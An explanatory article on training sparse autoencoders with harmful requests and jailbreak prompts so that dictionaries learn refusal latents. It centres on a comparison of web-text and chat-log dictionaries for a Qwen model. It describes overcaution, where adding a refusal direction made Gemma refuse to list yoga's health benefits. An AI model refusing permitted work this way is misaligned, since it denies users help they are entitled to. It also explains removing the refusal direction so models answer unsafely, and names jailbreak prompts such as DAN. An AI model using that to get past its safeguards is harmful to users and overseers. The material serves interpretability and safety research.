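# Harmful Requests and Jailbreak Prompts as Training Data for Sparse Autoencoders

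## Sparse dictionaries, refusal, and why a rare kind of prompt may get no latent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a small neural network that reconstructs a language model's internal activations from a few active directions out of many thousands. Each direction is an entry in the dictionary, called a latent. Interpretability researchers use latents to study what a model represents. For example, one latent fires on mentions of a certain bridge, another on errors in code, and another on text about deception. An SAE learns its latents without labels, from whatever text its makers run through the model. Most published dictionaries have been trained on general text, such as web pages, books and code of the kind used to pretrain language models.

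General text contains plenty of writing about harm but far fewer harmful requests, which are prompts asking a model to help cause harm. Fewer still have jailbreak framing, the personas and fictions that users add to a request to stop the model from refusing. Several research groups have therefore added such prompts, or logs of real chats, to the data on which they train dictionaries. A refusal latent found after this change may not be new, since a dictionary trained on general text may already have had it. Even a new latent may be of little use for detecting harmful requests or changing how the model answers them.

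### Activations, encoder and decoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a long vector of numbers for each token through its layers. Each layer adds its result to that vector. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is the activation x that most SAEs rebuild. SAEs rely on the assumption that the model represents concepts as directions in this space, and that it fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by making the directions nearly perpendicular. Only a few concepts are present on any one token, so a short list of directions should describe its activation.

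The SAE has two layers. The encoder turns the activation into a list z of latent activations, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximate activation x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most latents stay silent on most tokens. Column i of W_dec is the direction of latent i, and z_i is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction. With each direction scaled to length one, the loss that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimised for the Anthropic model Claude 3 Sonnet is the average over tokens of

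‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is a sparsity penalty that adds λ for each unit of activation. Researchers usually describe the result with two numbers: L0, the average number of latents active on a token, and explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction accounts for. The Claude dictionaries had an L0 below 300 and an explained variance of at least 65%.

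Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero, and the loss is the squared error alone. This fixes L0 at k and removes the penalty's side effect of shrinking every positive activation towards zero. Two other variants are common in the literature on refusal. BatchTopK picks the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which training adjusts.

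### The refusal direction

Chat models go through extra training that makes them decline harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, located much of this behaviour in one vector. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions from published test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They then recorded the activations on the template tokens that stand between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply. At a given layer and token position, the refusal direction is the difference of the two averages:

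r = (mean of x over harmful instructions) − (mean of x over harmless instructions)

Every combination of layer and position gives a candidate. The researchers tested the candidates on 32 further prompts of each kind and kept the one that best met three criteria: removing it should disable refusal, adding it should cause refusal, and other behaviour should change as little as possible.

They tested the chosen vector on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. To remove the direction, they subtracted from every activation its component along r̂, the version of r with length one:

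x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the benchmark JailbreakBench. Removing the direction from all layers and tokens sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

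r is a convenient target for research on dictionaries because anyone can compute it without an SAE and then check whether a dictionary contains it. But it is imprecise, because the two sets of prompts differ both in whether the request is harmful and in whether the model is about to refuse, and a difference of averages mixes these two differences.

There is also more than one kind of refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, assistance with crime, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests too vague to answer. On Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Adding any of them raised refusal in much the same way, on both harmful and benign prompts. Removing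 the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety sets. Using existing dictionaries, the researchers also found a core of latents common to many kinds of refusal and a tail of latents specific to one kind. There may therefore be no single latent that represents refusal in general.

### What a latent for a rare concept is worth

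A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and training lowers an average over tokens. A simple calculation shows what this means for rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs on a fraction p of tokens, always with size a along its own direction, and no other latent covers that direction. Without a latent of its own, each occurrence adds a² to the loss. A dedicated latent with activation f changes that cost to (a − f)² + λf. The cost is lowest at f = a − λ/2, where it equals λa − λ²/4. The saving per occurrence is

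a² − λa + λ²/4 = (a − λ/2)²

and the saving per token, averaged over all the training text, is p(a − λ/2)². (If a is below λ/2, the best activation is zero and the latent saves nothing.) With λ = 2, two concepts compare as follows.

| Concept | Frequency p | Size a | Saving per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but strong | 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Commoner but weaker | 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Rare but strong, after oversampling | 10⁻⁴ | 6 | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |

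If only one latent is left, it goes to the more common concept, even though the rare one is stronger. Oversampling, which gives a topic a larger share of the training data than it has in ordinary text, reverses this outcome. A hundredfold increase is more than enough in this example, because the two concepts tie when the rare one reaches a frequency of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. If only its size changed, the rare concept would have to grow from 6 to about 10.5 to tie.

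If oversampling adds text that makes up 1% of the new mixture, every concept that occurs only in the old text becomes 1% less frequent, and concepts that were barely frequent enough to get a latent may lose theirs. No one would notice the original gap from the usual quality figures, because the missing concept adds only pa², or 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, to the average squared error.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a general version of this argument. They treat training as dividing N latents among the features in the data to minimise Σ p_i L_i(n_i), where p_i is the frequency of feature i and L_i(n_i) is the loss that remains on it when it has n_i latents. If every feature is either present or absent, and all have the same size when present, the best division gives one latent to each of the N most frequent features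 and none to the rest.

This argument is a heuristic. Training doesn't allocate latents strictly by how much loss each one saves, and the assumption that no other latent covers the direction is especially doubtful for refusal. Suppose the dictionary already has a broad latent for talk of harm, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the rare concept in the table. That latent alone cuts the loss on each occurrence from 36 to about 21.6. A dedicated latent would cut it to 11, which saves only about 10.6 more, compared with the 25 in the table. The better the dictionary already represents harm in general, the less a more specific latent would reduce the loss.

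A common feature can also take up more than one latent. Michaud and colleagues point to feature manifolds, which are features that vary along several dimensions, like positions on a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its loss slightly by covering a manifold with ever narrower latents. In one of their simulations, a single common manifold took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features. But on toy manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss. Michaud and colleagues do not know which geometry real models have, so it is unclear whether real dictionaries behave like the simulation.

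SAEs also learn rare features more slowly. An SAE adjusts its directions in small steps, each computed from a batch of text. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for an isolated feature, the average step is proportional to the feature's frequency. The same error in a direction therefore produces an average correction a hundred times smaller at p = 10⁻⁶ than at p = 10⁻⁴. Adam, the optimiser used to train most SAEs, reduces this gap but does not eliminate it. The paper's own training rule divides out the frequency, and on synthetic data it detected the rarest quarter of features better than the standard methods tested. Oversampling addresses the same problem by making rare features more frequent in the training data.

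An experiment by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, makes it plausible that slow learning matters even without a shortage of latents. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with frequencies ranging from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, and trained dictionaries with one latent per feature. All four types of SAE reached an explained variance of 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types still recovered almost none, so for those three, making a concept more common would not by itself guarantee a clean latent.

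### How often a concept has to occur

The best-known measurement on a large model comes from Templeton and colleagues, who trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Many of these were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 1, 2.7 and 12 million live ones. They then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and checked whether each concept had a latent. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt naming it, had a language model describe the five most active latents, and had a human judge whether any description was specific to that concept. They also counted how often each concept's name occurred in a stand-in for the training data.

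Common concepts nearly always had latents, and rare ones seldom did. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. This threshold was about one occurrence per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and one per 12 million for the largest. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

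The rule was derived from single unambiguous words in very large dictionaries, so it may not hold for refusal, but it is still useful to apply it to the dictionary sizes that most safety experiments use. In a dictionary with 32,768 live latents, a concept would need to appear about once in 33,000 tokens to get its own latent. As an invented example, suppose that one conversation in a hundred in a set of chat logs contains a harmful request, that conversations average 500 tokens, and that refusal is represented on five template tokens after each such request. Refusal then appears once in 10,000 tokens, which is well above the threshold. If harmful requests were a hundred times rarer, it would appear once in a million tokens, which is far below it. A modest change in the data could therefore move a concept across the threshold in a small dictionary while making no difference in a very large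 one.

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on a mixture very similar to Claude's own training data, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in both. When a dictionary lacked a latent for a rare concept, it was therefore unclear whether the dictionary had seen too few examples or Claude had seen too few and represented the concept only faintly. Oversampling the concept in the dictionary's training data can help only in the first case.

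In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) held the model fixed and changed only the SAE's training data. They used a small physics sample to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a web corpus, then continued training an existing SAE for Gemma 2B, with 16,384 latents, on those tokens. As a control, they continued training the same SAE on the full corpus. They counted a rare physics word as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some latent most strongly promotes. The specialised SAE covered a clearly higher proportion of these words, and a repeat with toxic text gave a similar result. So the SAE's training data matters, at least for rare words. Repeated passes over the small physics sample improved results on similar text but worsened them on physics instructions in another format. Jailbreak prompts often share a template, so an SAE trained on them could overfit in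 the same way.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give the frequency rule a firmer mathematical basis. They assume that a model's representations consist of a fixed set of basic features. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, a dictionary with m latents recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. Larger dictionaries therefore recover features further down the frequency ranking of *their own training data*. In simulations, the dictionaries recovered many more features than the proof guarantees.

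They tested the theory on two text-embedding models, which turn whole passages into vectors. Dictionaries of 16,384 latents, trained on different collections of text, shared 26 to 59% of their directions, counting two directions as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. A general dictionary and a safety dictionary should therefore overlap substantially but not completely. Some of the difference would arise even if the data were the same, because, as Peng and colleagues note from earlier work, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values also learn partly different latents. An experimenter who finds an unmatched latent after adding jailbreak prompts therefore needs to train a second SAE on the old data, with new starting values, before attributing the latent to the prompts.

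### Splitting, spreading and other reasons for a missing latent

A new latent can also be a narrower version of one that a smaller dictionary already had. In a larger dictionary, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones with similar directions, which researchers call feature splitting. The smallest Claude dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The larger dictionaries also had latents about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest, so a larger dictionary can add new concepts as well as split old ones. Extra safety data could likewise split an existing latent for harm into latents for weapons, fraud and self-harm. These may be useful, but they would add detail to a concept the dictionary already covered.

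Splitting may reverse in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues followed a latent for words beginning with "a". As the dictionary grew, the latent matched its category less well at first, then well again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries more active latents per token. If a broad refusal latent seems to have split up, the cause could therefore be a sparsity setting that is too strict.

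A search for a latent can fail for three reasons, each with a different remedy. The first is that the model may not represent the concept at all, in which case no dictionary will find it. The usual check is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled activations. If the probe can identify the concept in new examples, the activations contain that information. Arditi and colleagues showed that the models they studied do represent refusal.

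A model may represent a concept that its dictionary has not learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough on request, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a latent in its largest dictionary. More data, more latents or a better training rule might fill this gap. Researchers have tried changing the data, by training a dictionary for Qwen 1.5 Chat on chat logs and by adding bioweapons text to the training mix of a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

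The dictionary may instead express the concept through several latents at once. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York State would together identify New York City. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that, in image models, groups of latents capture visual attributes better than single latents do. It also gives an example of rarity: purple underparts appeared in very few of the bird photographs and got no latent of their own. New data might produce a single latent for a concept that was spread over many, but a user who can work with a group of latents may not need that.

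### Tests for a refusal latent

The most direct test is to compute r, take its cosine similarity with the direction of every latent, and report the highest value. That value rises with the number of latents, so only dictionaries of equal size can be compared fairly. In the study of image models, the matching scores of an *untrained* SAE rose steadily as its size increased from 128 to 4,096 latents.

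A related test is to count how many latents are needed to rebuild r to a given accuracy. If one or two are enough, the dictionary represents the concept compactly, whereas needing dozens means that the concept is spread across many latents or that the dictionary mostly fails to capture it.

Neither figure shows what a latent responds to. To find out, researchers read the passages on which it fires most strongly, or have a language model read them. This can make a wrong description look right. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "fires on *stop*" still earned a high automated score, because the scoring method hardly penalizes descriptions that are too broad. Similarly, a latent for the word "bomb" can be mistaken for a latent for harmful requests until someone tests it on harmless text that uses the word, such as a history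 of the Second World War.

Causal tests intervene on the model. Removing a latent's direction should make the model refuse less, and adding it, which is a form of steering, should make it refuse more. The important comparison is with r itself, which takes almost no compute to find. A fair test also measures whether the intervention harms the model's other abilities.

The remaining test is performance on a task, such as using the activation of one or a few latents to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Gao and colleagues used 61 such classification tasks and scored each dictionary by its best single latent. The baseline for this test is a linear probe, and the hardest version is out-of-distribution, using data of a different kind from the training data.

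A good score on these tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because dictionaries with nearly random directions score about as well. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries whose directions had to stay close to random starting values and compared them with normal ones on Gemma 2 2B. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on classification with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. To show that harmful prompts improve a dictionary, an experiment therefore has to find a gain over a matched dictionary trained without them.

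## Qwen 1.5 Chat: a dictionary trained on web text against one trained on chat logs

The most direct comparison of web text with chat text comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two dictionaries of the same size and type on the activations of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained one on the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books and code, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS), a set of one million logged conversations between people and chatbots. The LMSYS dictionary represented the model's refusal direction r far better. The logs include harmful requests among much other text, so interpreting this result requires knowing what they contain.

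### What the chat logs contain

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations collected between April and August 2023 on a free website that needed no registration. The site offered 25 models, and on its Chatbot Arena pages people could talk to two of them side by side. The conversations came from about 210,000 IP addresses, and nearly half were with a single open model, Vicuna-13B. A typical conversation has two exchanges, each with a prompt of about 70 tokens and a reply of about 215.

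Zheng and colleagues kept unsafe conversations in the data so that others could study them. They ran every message through OpenAI's moderation filter, an automatic classifier, and counted a conversation as unsafe if the filter flagged any message. This classed 54,427 conversations, about 5% of the total, as unsafe. Of these, 62% contain sexual content, 39% harassment, 17% violence, 7% hate and 2% self-harm, with some conversations in several categories. None of these five categories covers fraud or hacking, which are common in tests of refusal.

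The true share of harmful conversations is probably higher, because Zheng and colleagues found many that the filter had missed. They built a hard test from toxic messages that an earlier version of the filter had let through. The newer version scored 0.36 on this test and GPT-4 scored 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms.

The paper also counts jailbreak attempts, but it defines them loosely. A conversation is an attempt if the filter flagged anything the user wrote, and a success if it flagged anything the model wrote. An explicit request therefore counts as an attempt even without a persona or fictional framing, while a request disguised well enough to get past the filter does not.

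| Model | Conversations | Attempts | Attempts as share | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 3.2% | 13,463 |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 4.9% | 2,112 |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 22.8% | 6,721 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 2.8% | 53 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 2.3% | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 5.0% | 109 |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 78 | 3.5% | 18 |

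The high share for Vicuna-33B may be partly due to repeated prompts. Zheng and colleagues did not remove duplicates from these counts, and when they grouped the prompts by topic, they found clusters of near-identical ones, probably submitted by scripts. The two Vicuna models account for more than 80% of the attempts in the table, and they usually complied. LMSYS therefore contains many harmful requests but comparatively few refusals.

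Its users were also not typical chatbot users. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which analyses the 777,453 English conversations, describes them as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models. Adversarial and explicit prompts are concentrated near the start of these sessions.

WildChat, the other large public collection from that period, has a higher toxic share. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their conversations, and gathered just over a million between April 2023 and May 2024. At least one of two classifiers, OpenAI's filter and an open model called Detoxify, flagged 10.46% of user messages. Both flagged only 3.73%, but a manual check found that most of the messages flagged by just one were toxic too. OpenAI's filter flagged 6.05%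 of user messages in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS, although the LMSYS figure comes from a random sample of only 1,000 examples. *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection from several chatbot platforms, has a rate of 2.9%, close to that of LMSYS.

The OpenAI filter classifies 88.5% of the toxic user messages in WildChat as sexual. Zhao and colleagues also searched for well-known jailbreak prompts, many of which users had copied word for word from the internet. The seven most prominent appear 9,845 times in total. One of them, "Do Anything Now" (DAN), came from 531 users. Narotica appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. Because such logs repeat the same few texts many times, a dictionary trained on them could learn latents for particular prompts without learning one for jailbreak framing in general.

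A rough estimate from the LMSYS figures suggests that refusal is common enough to meet the frequency rule from the Claude dictionaries. An average conversation has about 568 tokens. If each flagged conversation contains one harmful request, and the model represents refusal on the five template tokens that follow it, then refusal occurs on about one token in 2,100. That is well above the threshold of one in 33,000 for a dictionary with 32,768 live latents, and would still be above it if the model refused only one in ten of the flagged requests.

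### Two dictionaries for one model

Kissane and colleagues trained both dictionaries on 400 million tokens each, using identical settings. Each is an ordinary ReLU dictionary with 32,768 latents and a sparsity penalty. Both reconstruct the residual stream at layer 13 of 24, where the researchers had already found a refusal direction that worked well.

The researchers put both kinds of text into Qwen's chat format. They placed each Pile passage in a user turn, as if it were an instruction, then opened an assistant turn and left it empty. For LMSYS, the user turn held the real instruction and the assistant turn held the logged reply. The Pile dictionary's training data therefore included template tokens, but they came after web text and seldom after anything resembling a request.

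On each kind of text, the dictionary trained on that kind scores better on the standard quality measures. The table also includes two dictionaries that the researchers trained on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training.

| Model | Training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | LMSYS | LMSYS | 57 | 81.2% |
| Chat | Pile | LMSYS | 75 | 75.4% |
| Chat | LMSYS | Pile | 71 | 74.2% |
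| Chat | Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% |
| Base | LMSYS | LMSYS | 54 | 80.1% |
| Base | Pile | Pile | 56 | 79.3% |

On chat text, the LMSYS dictionary used 18 fewer latents per token than the Pile dictionary and still explained almost six percentage points more of the variance. On web text, the Pile dictionary had the advantage, by a slightly larger margin. These are averages over 20 passages of 2,048 tokens, so small differences mean little.

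The researchers also replaced the model's activations with each dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much the model's next-token prediction loss rose. On chat text, it rose by 0.39 with the LMSYS dictionary and 0.50 with the Pile dictionary. On web text, it rose by 0.62 with the LMSYS dictionary and 0.28 with the Pile dictionary. By this measure, the LMSYS dictionary's disadvantage on web text was larger than the Pile dictionary's disadvantage on chat text. This is a reason to train on both kinds of text if a single dictionary is meant for every purpose.

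None of these figures measures refusal specifically, since a dictionary could explain six points more of the variance by reconstructing greetings and coding questions better.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction

To test refusal itself, Kissane and colleagues computed r from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, using the activation at the last token before the reply. They then passed the same activations through each dictionary and computed the difference of averages again from the reconstructions. The decoder's constant term cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

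r̂_SAE = Σ μ_i d_i

where d_i is the direction of latent i, scaled to length one, and μ_i is its average activation on the harmful instructions minus its average on the harmless ones. A latent with a large positive μ_i is more active on harmful instructions, and one with a large negative μ_i is more active on harmless ones.

The researchers compared r̂_SAE with r by cosine similarity and by relative error, which is the length of r − r̂_SAE divided by the length of r. The LMSYS dictionary reconstructed r more accurately by both measures.

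The researchers also tested how few latents would do. For each dictionary they took the k latents with the largest μ_i, ignoring sign, and used linear regression to find the coefficients c_i that minimise

‖r − Σ c_i d_i‖²

They repeated this for different values of k. A single latent from the LMSYS dictionary gave a smaller error than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary.

That comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the researchers ranked latents by μ_i rather than by how much each helps rebuild r. With a single latent, the smallest possible squared error, as a fraction of the squared length of r, is 1 − cos², where cos is the cosine similarity between that latent and r. The best single latent is therefore the one with the highest absolute cosine similarity. In the Pile dictionary, that was latent 25271, which is not among the three with the largest μ_i. Picking latents by fit might have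 required fewer than 32.

Such a search would not have changed which dictionary did better at k = 1. Kissane and colleagues also found the latent in each dictionary with the highest cosine similarity to r, and that similarity was much higher in the LMSYS dictionary. The comparison is fair because the two dictionaries are the same size.

### The end of a harmful request

Kissane and colleagues took the three latents with the largest μ_i in each dictionary and read the passages that activated each one most strongly, out of about 4 million tokens of LMSYS text.

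| Dictionary | Latent | μ_i | Where it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 25840 | 1.55 | Template tokens after a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| LMSYS | 16770 | 0.92 | The same position, often after a sexual request |
| LMSYS | 11816 | −0.79 | Template tokens after a harmless instruction |
| Pile | 9542 | 1.18 | Template tokens, often after an assistant's reply |
| Pile | 26531 | 0.99 | Line breaks and some template tokens, often in text about chemistry |
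| Pile | 12276 | −0.84 | Template tokens after a harmless instruction |

The LMSYS latents give a simple account of r: two correspond to the end of a harmful request and one to the end of a harmless one. Latent 16770 has a sexual theme, as do most flagged conversations in LMSYS. Logs with more requests about weapons or fraud might have produced a different specialised latent.

Latent 12276 in the Pile dictionary fires after harmless instructions, much as latent 11816 does in the LMSYS dictionary, so the Pile dictionary captures some information about the text before the template tokens. A plausible explanation is that the template tokens follow harmless text in nearly all of the wrapped Pile passages. The Pile dictionary lacked a clean latent for the same position after a harmful request. This suggests that the chat format alone doesn't explain the difference, but the evidence is weak because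 the researchers describe their reading of the latents as shallow.

In the Pile dictionary, the latent most similar to r is latent 25271, which tends to fire on or near harmful words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", wherever they occur in the message. Kissane and colleagues interpret it as a broad latent for references to harm. Latent 25840 in the LMSYS dictionary fires mostly at the end of the request, where the model is about to answer or refuse. If used to detect harmful requests, latent 25271 could fire on harmless mentions of harmful words and miss harmful requests that don't contain them.

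In a causal test, latent 25840 had more influence on whether the model refused than latent 25271 did, and slightly more than r itself.

Kissane and colleagues suspect that the dictionaries differ because harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for a dictionary trained on it to learn a dedicated latent. They did not count such instructions in either dataset. The Pile dictionary's broad latent makes their explanation more plausible, since it leaves less to gain from learning a narrower one.

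The researchers read passages only from chat logs, which may partly explain why the top Pile latents look vague. A latent that fires on line breaks in chemistry text might have a clear meaning on web pages. This doesn't affect the scores for rebuilding r, which don't require anyone to read passages.

### Requests without replies, and a model without chat training

LMSYS contains both requests and replies, and either could have improved the dictionary. To separate their effects, Kissane and colleagues trained a dictionary on the LMSYS instructions alone, about 100 million tokens. This dictionary also beat the Pile dictionary at rebuilding r and on many of the other tests, despite being trained on a quarter as much text.

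An average LMSYS prompt is about a quarter as long as a full exchange, so 100 million tokens of instructions contain about as many requests as 400 million tokens of conversation. The control therefore shows that a dictionary can learn refusal without the replies, but not whether it could do so from a quarter as many requests.

Replies should matter little for r in any case, because a language model reads from left to right and its activation at the end of a request cannot depend on the reply that follows. Qwen can be about to refuse even if the logged reply, written by Vicuna, complies. The researchers point out that replies written by Qwen itself might improve latents for other behaviours, but they did not test this.

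For the other control, which varied the model, Kissane and colleagues trained two more dictionaries on activations from the Qwen base model, one on each dataset, with the same training tokens, settings and chat formatting. They compared all four dictionaries with the same r, computed from the chat model. The dictionary trained on the base model and LMSYS rebuilt r more accurately than the one trained on the chat model and the Pile, and its closest latent was more similar to r. For this task, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model.

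A base model has had no chat training to make it decline requests. If its activations yield a latent close to r, that latent may represent the harmfulness of a request more than a decision to refuse it. Closeness to r can't show which, because r mixes the two, so "harmful request" is a safer label for such a latent than "refusal".

### How far the result reaches

Kissane and colleagues call their post an interim report. Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat is a very small model, and they warn that the result may not hold for larger models or other families. Before the experiment, Krzyzanowski had found that r was spread over many latents in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary trained on pretraining data. General dictionaries therefore represent r poorly in at least one model besides Qwen, but the Gemma observation doesn't show whether training on chat logs would help.

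They trained one dictionary per dataset and model, at a single sparsity setting, so variation between random seeds could explain part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because training on LMSYS text also gave better results with the base model and with instructions alone. They also used only ReLU dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues found that some types of dictionary recover rare features from artificial data much better than others, so a TopK dictionary trained on the Pile might have done better.

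If harmful requests are too rare in the Pile for a dictionary of 32,768 latents to learn the missing latent, a much larger dictionary might learn it from the Pile alone. Kissane and colleagues suggested running their tests on existing Gemma 2 9B dictionaries with up to a million latents.

The main difficulty is that LMSYS and the Pile differ in many ways at once. LMSYS consists of short requests to chatbots, many of them about programming, and few passages in the Pile look like that. Template tokens are also more frequent in LMSYS because the texts between them are shorter. Any of these differences could have helped the dictionary represent the moment before a reply, and with it r. Kissane and colleagues showed that neither the logged replies nor the model's chat training was necessary for the gain. They did not train a dictionary on LMSYS with the harmful requests removed, which would have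 shown how much of the gain came from those requests. The experiment therefore supports training on chat logs, but provides much less evidence about adding harmful prompts.

The test is also narrow because r came from only 64 pairs of instructions, and Joad and colleagues obtained noticeably different directions from different kinds of refusal. A dictionary that rebuilds this r with one latent might need several to rebuild the direction for another kind of harmful request. Rebuilding r also doesn't show that a latent is good at detecting harmful intent, which DeepMind later tested with chat dictionaries for Gemma 2.

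In the comments on the post, a reader asked whether a dataset could be too narrow, and what would happen if a dictionary were trained only on examples of refusal. The reply was a guess that very narrow data would cause more feature splitting. A dictionary of the same size would have fewer concepts to learn and might use its spare latents for niche combinations of features, because one latent for a common combination adds less to the sparsity penalty than several separate ones. The reader then suggested making the dictionary smaller, which might also make it cheaper to study large models. The post tested neither idea, but the guess fits how dictionaries behave as they grow, and a dictionary trained only on refusals could end up with hundreds of latents for particular phrasings and none for refusal as a whole.

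### Published dictionaries that use chat logs

Goodfire, an interpretability company, had reached a similar conclusion about chat logs two months earlier. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a dictionary trained on LMSYS chat logs for layer 19 of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The company had also tried FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and found that the resulting latents were interesting but carried over less well to chat. It suggested that this was because many latents that influence a chat model's behaviour fire on template tokens, which ordinary web text lacks. In the Qwen experiment, the Pile dictionary's training data included template tokens and the dictionary still did worse, so their absence cannot be the whole explanation.

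Goodfire also tried mixing chat data with web text. This produced more varied latents, but far more of them were dead or fired very rarely, and they seemed less suitable for steering. The company suggested that each latent got too little training because the text became more varied while its amount stayed fixed. If that is right, adding harmful prompts to a broad mixture may require more training overall as well as a larger share of harmful prompts. Goodfire presented these comparisons as qualitative impressions.

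Goodfire then applied the same approach to larger models. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025) gives an L0 of 91 for the 8B dictionary, at layer 19, and 121 for the 70B dictionary, at layer 50. According to Goodfire's model card, the 70B dictionary was trained on LMSYS activations. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) found clusters of latents for biomedicine, physics, programming and the sounds of words, a surprisingly broad range for a dictionary trained only on chat.

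Goodfire removed harmful and dead latents from these dictionaries before offering public access through its API. It removed about 30% of the latents for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% of those for Llama 3.3 70B, but these figures don't measure how many were harmful because they include dead latents. Most of the harmful latents related to graphic descriptions of criminal content, which McGrath and colleagues trace to parts of LMSYS. The chat logs therefore did produce latents for some kinds of harm. If such latents are missing from the public version, the cause may be Goodfire's filtering rather than the training data.

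Andy Arditi, first author on the refusal-direction paper, released dictionaries trained on a mix of the two kinds of text. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, each trained on 500 million activations. According to the post, the mix was roughly 70% Pile, 30% LMSYS and 0.5% examples of insecure code and bad medical advice. Models fine-tuned on such examples can start to misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Upadhyaya and Sikdar followed the released training configuration in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), but they list the shares as 64% Pile, 35% LMSYS and 1% emergent-misalignment data.

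The 2025 post also contains the nearest thing to a replication of the Qwen comparison on a larger model. For layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained dictionaries on four datasets:

- the Pile, LMSYS and the misalignment examples
- the Pile and LMSYS
- LMSYS alone
- the Pile alone

Researchers fine-tuned Llama on bad medical advice and computed the change in its average activations. For each dictionary, they took the 200 latents whose directions were closest to this change and measured how far steering with each one shifted the model's answers to 32 two-choice questions about ethical conduct. The Pile dictionary yielded substantially fewer latents relevant to misalignment than the dictionaries trained with chat data. The extra 0.5% of misalignment examples was not essential, since LMSYS worked well without it.

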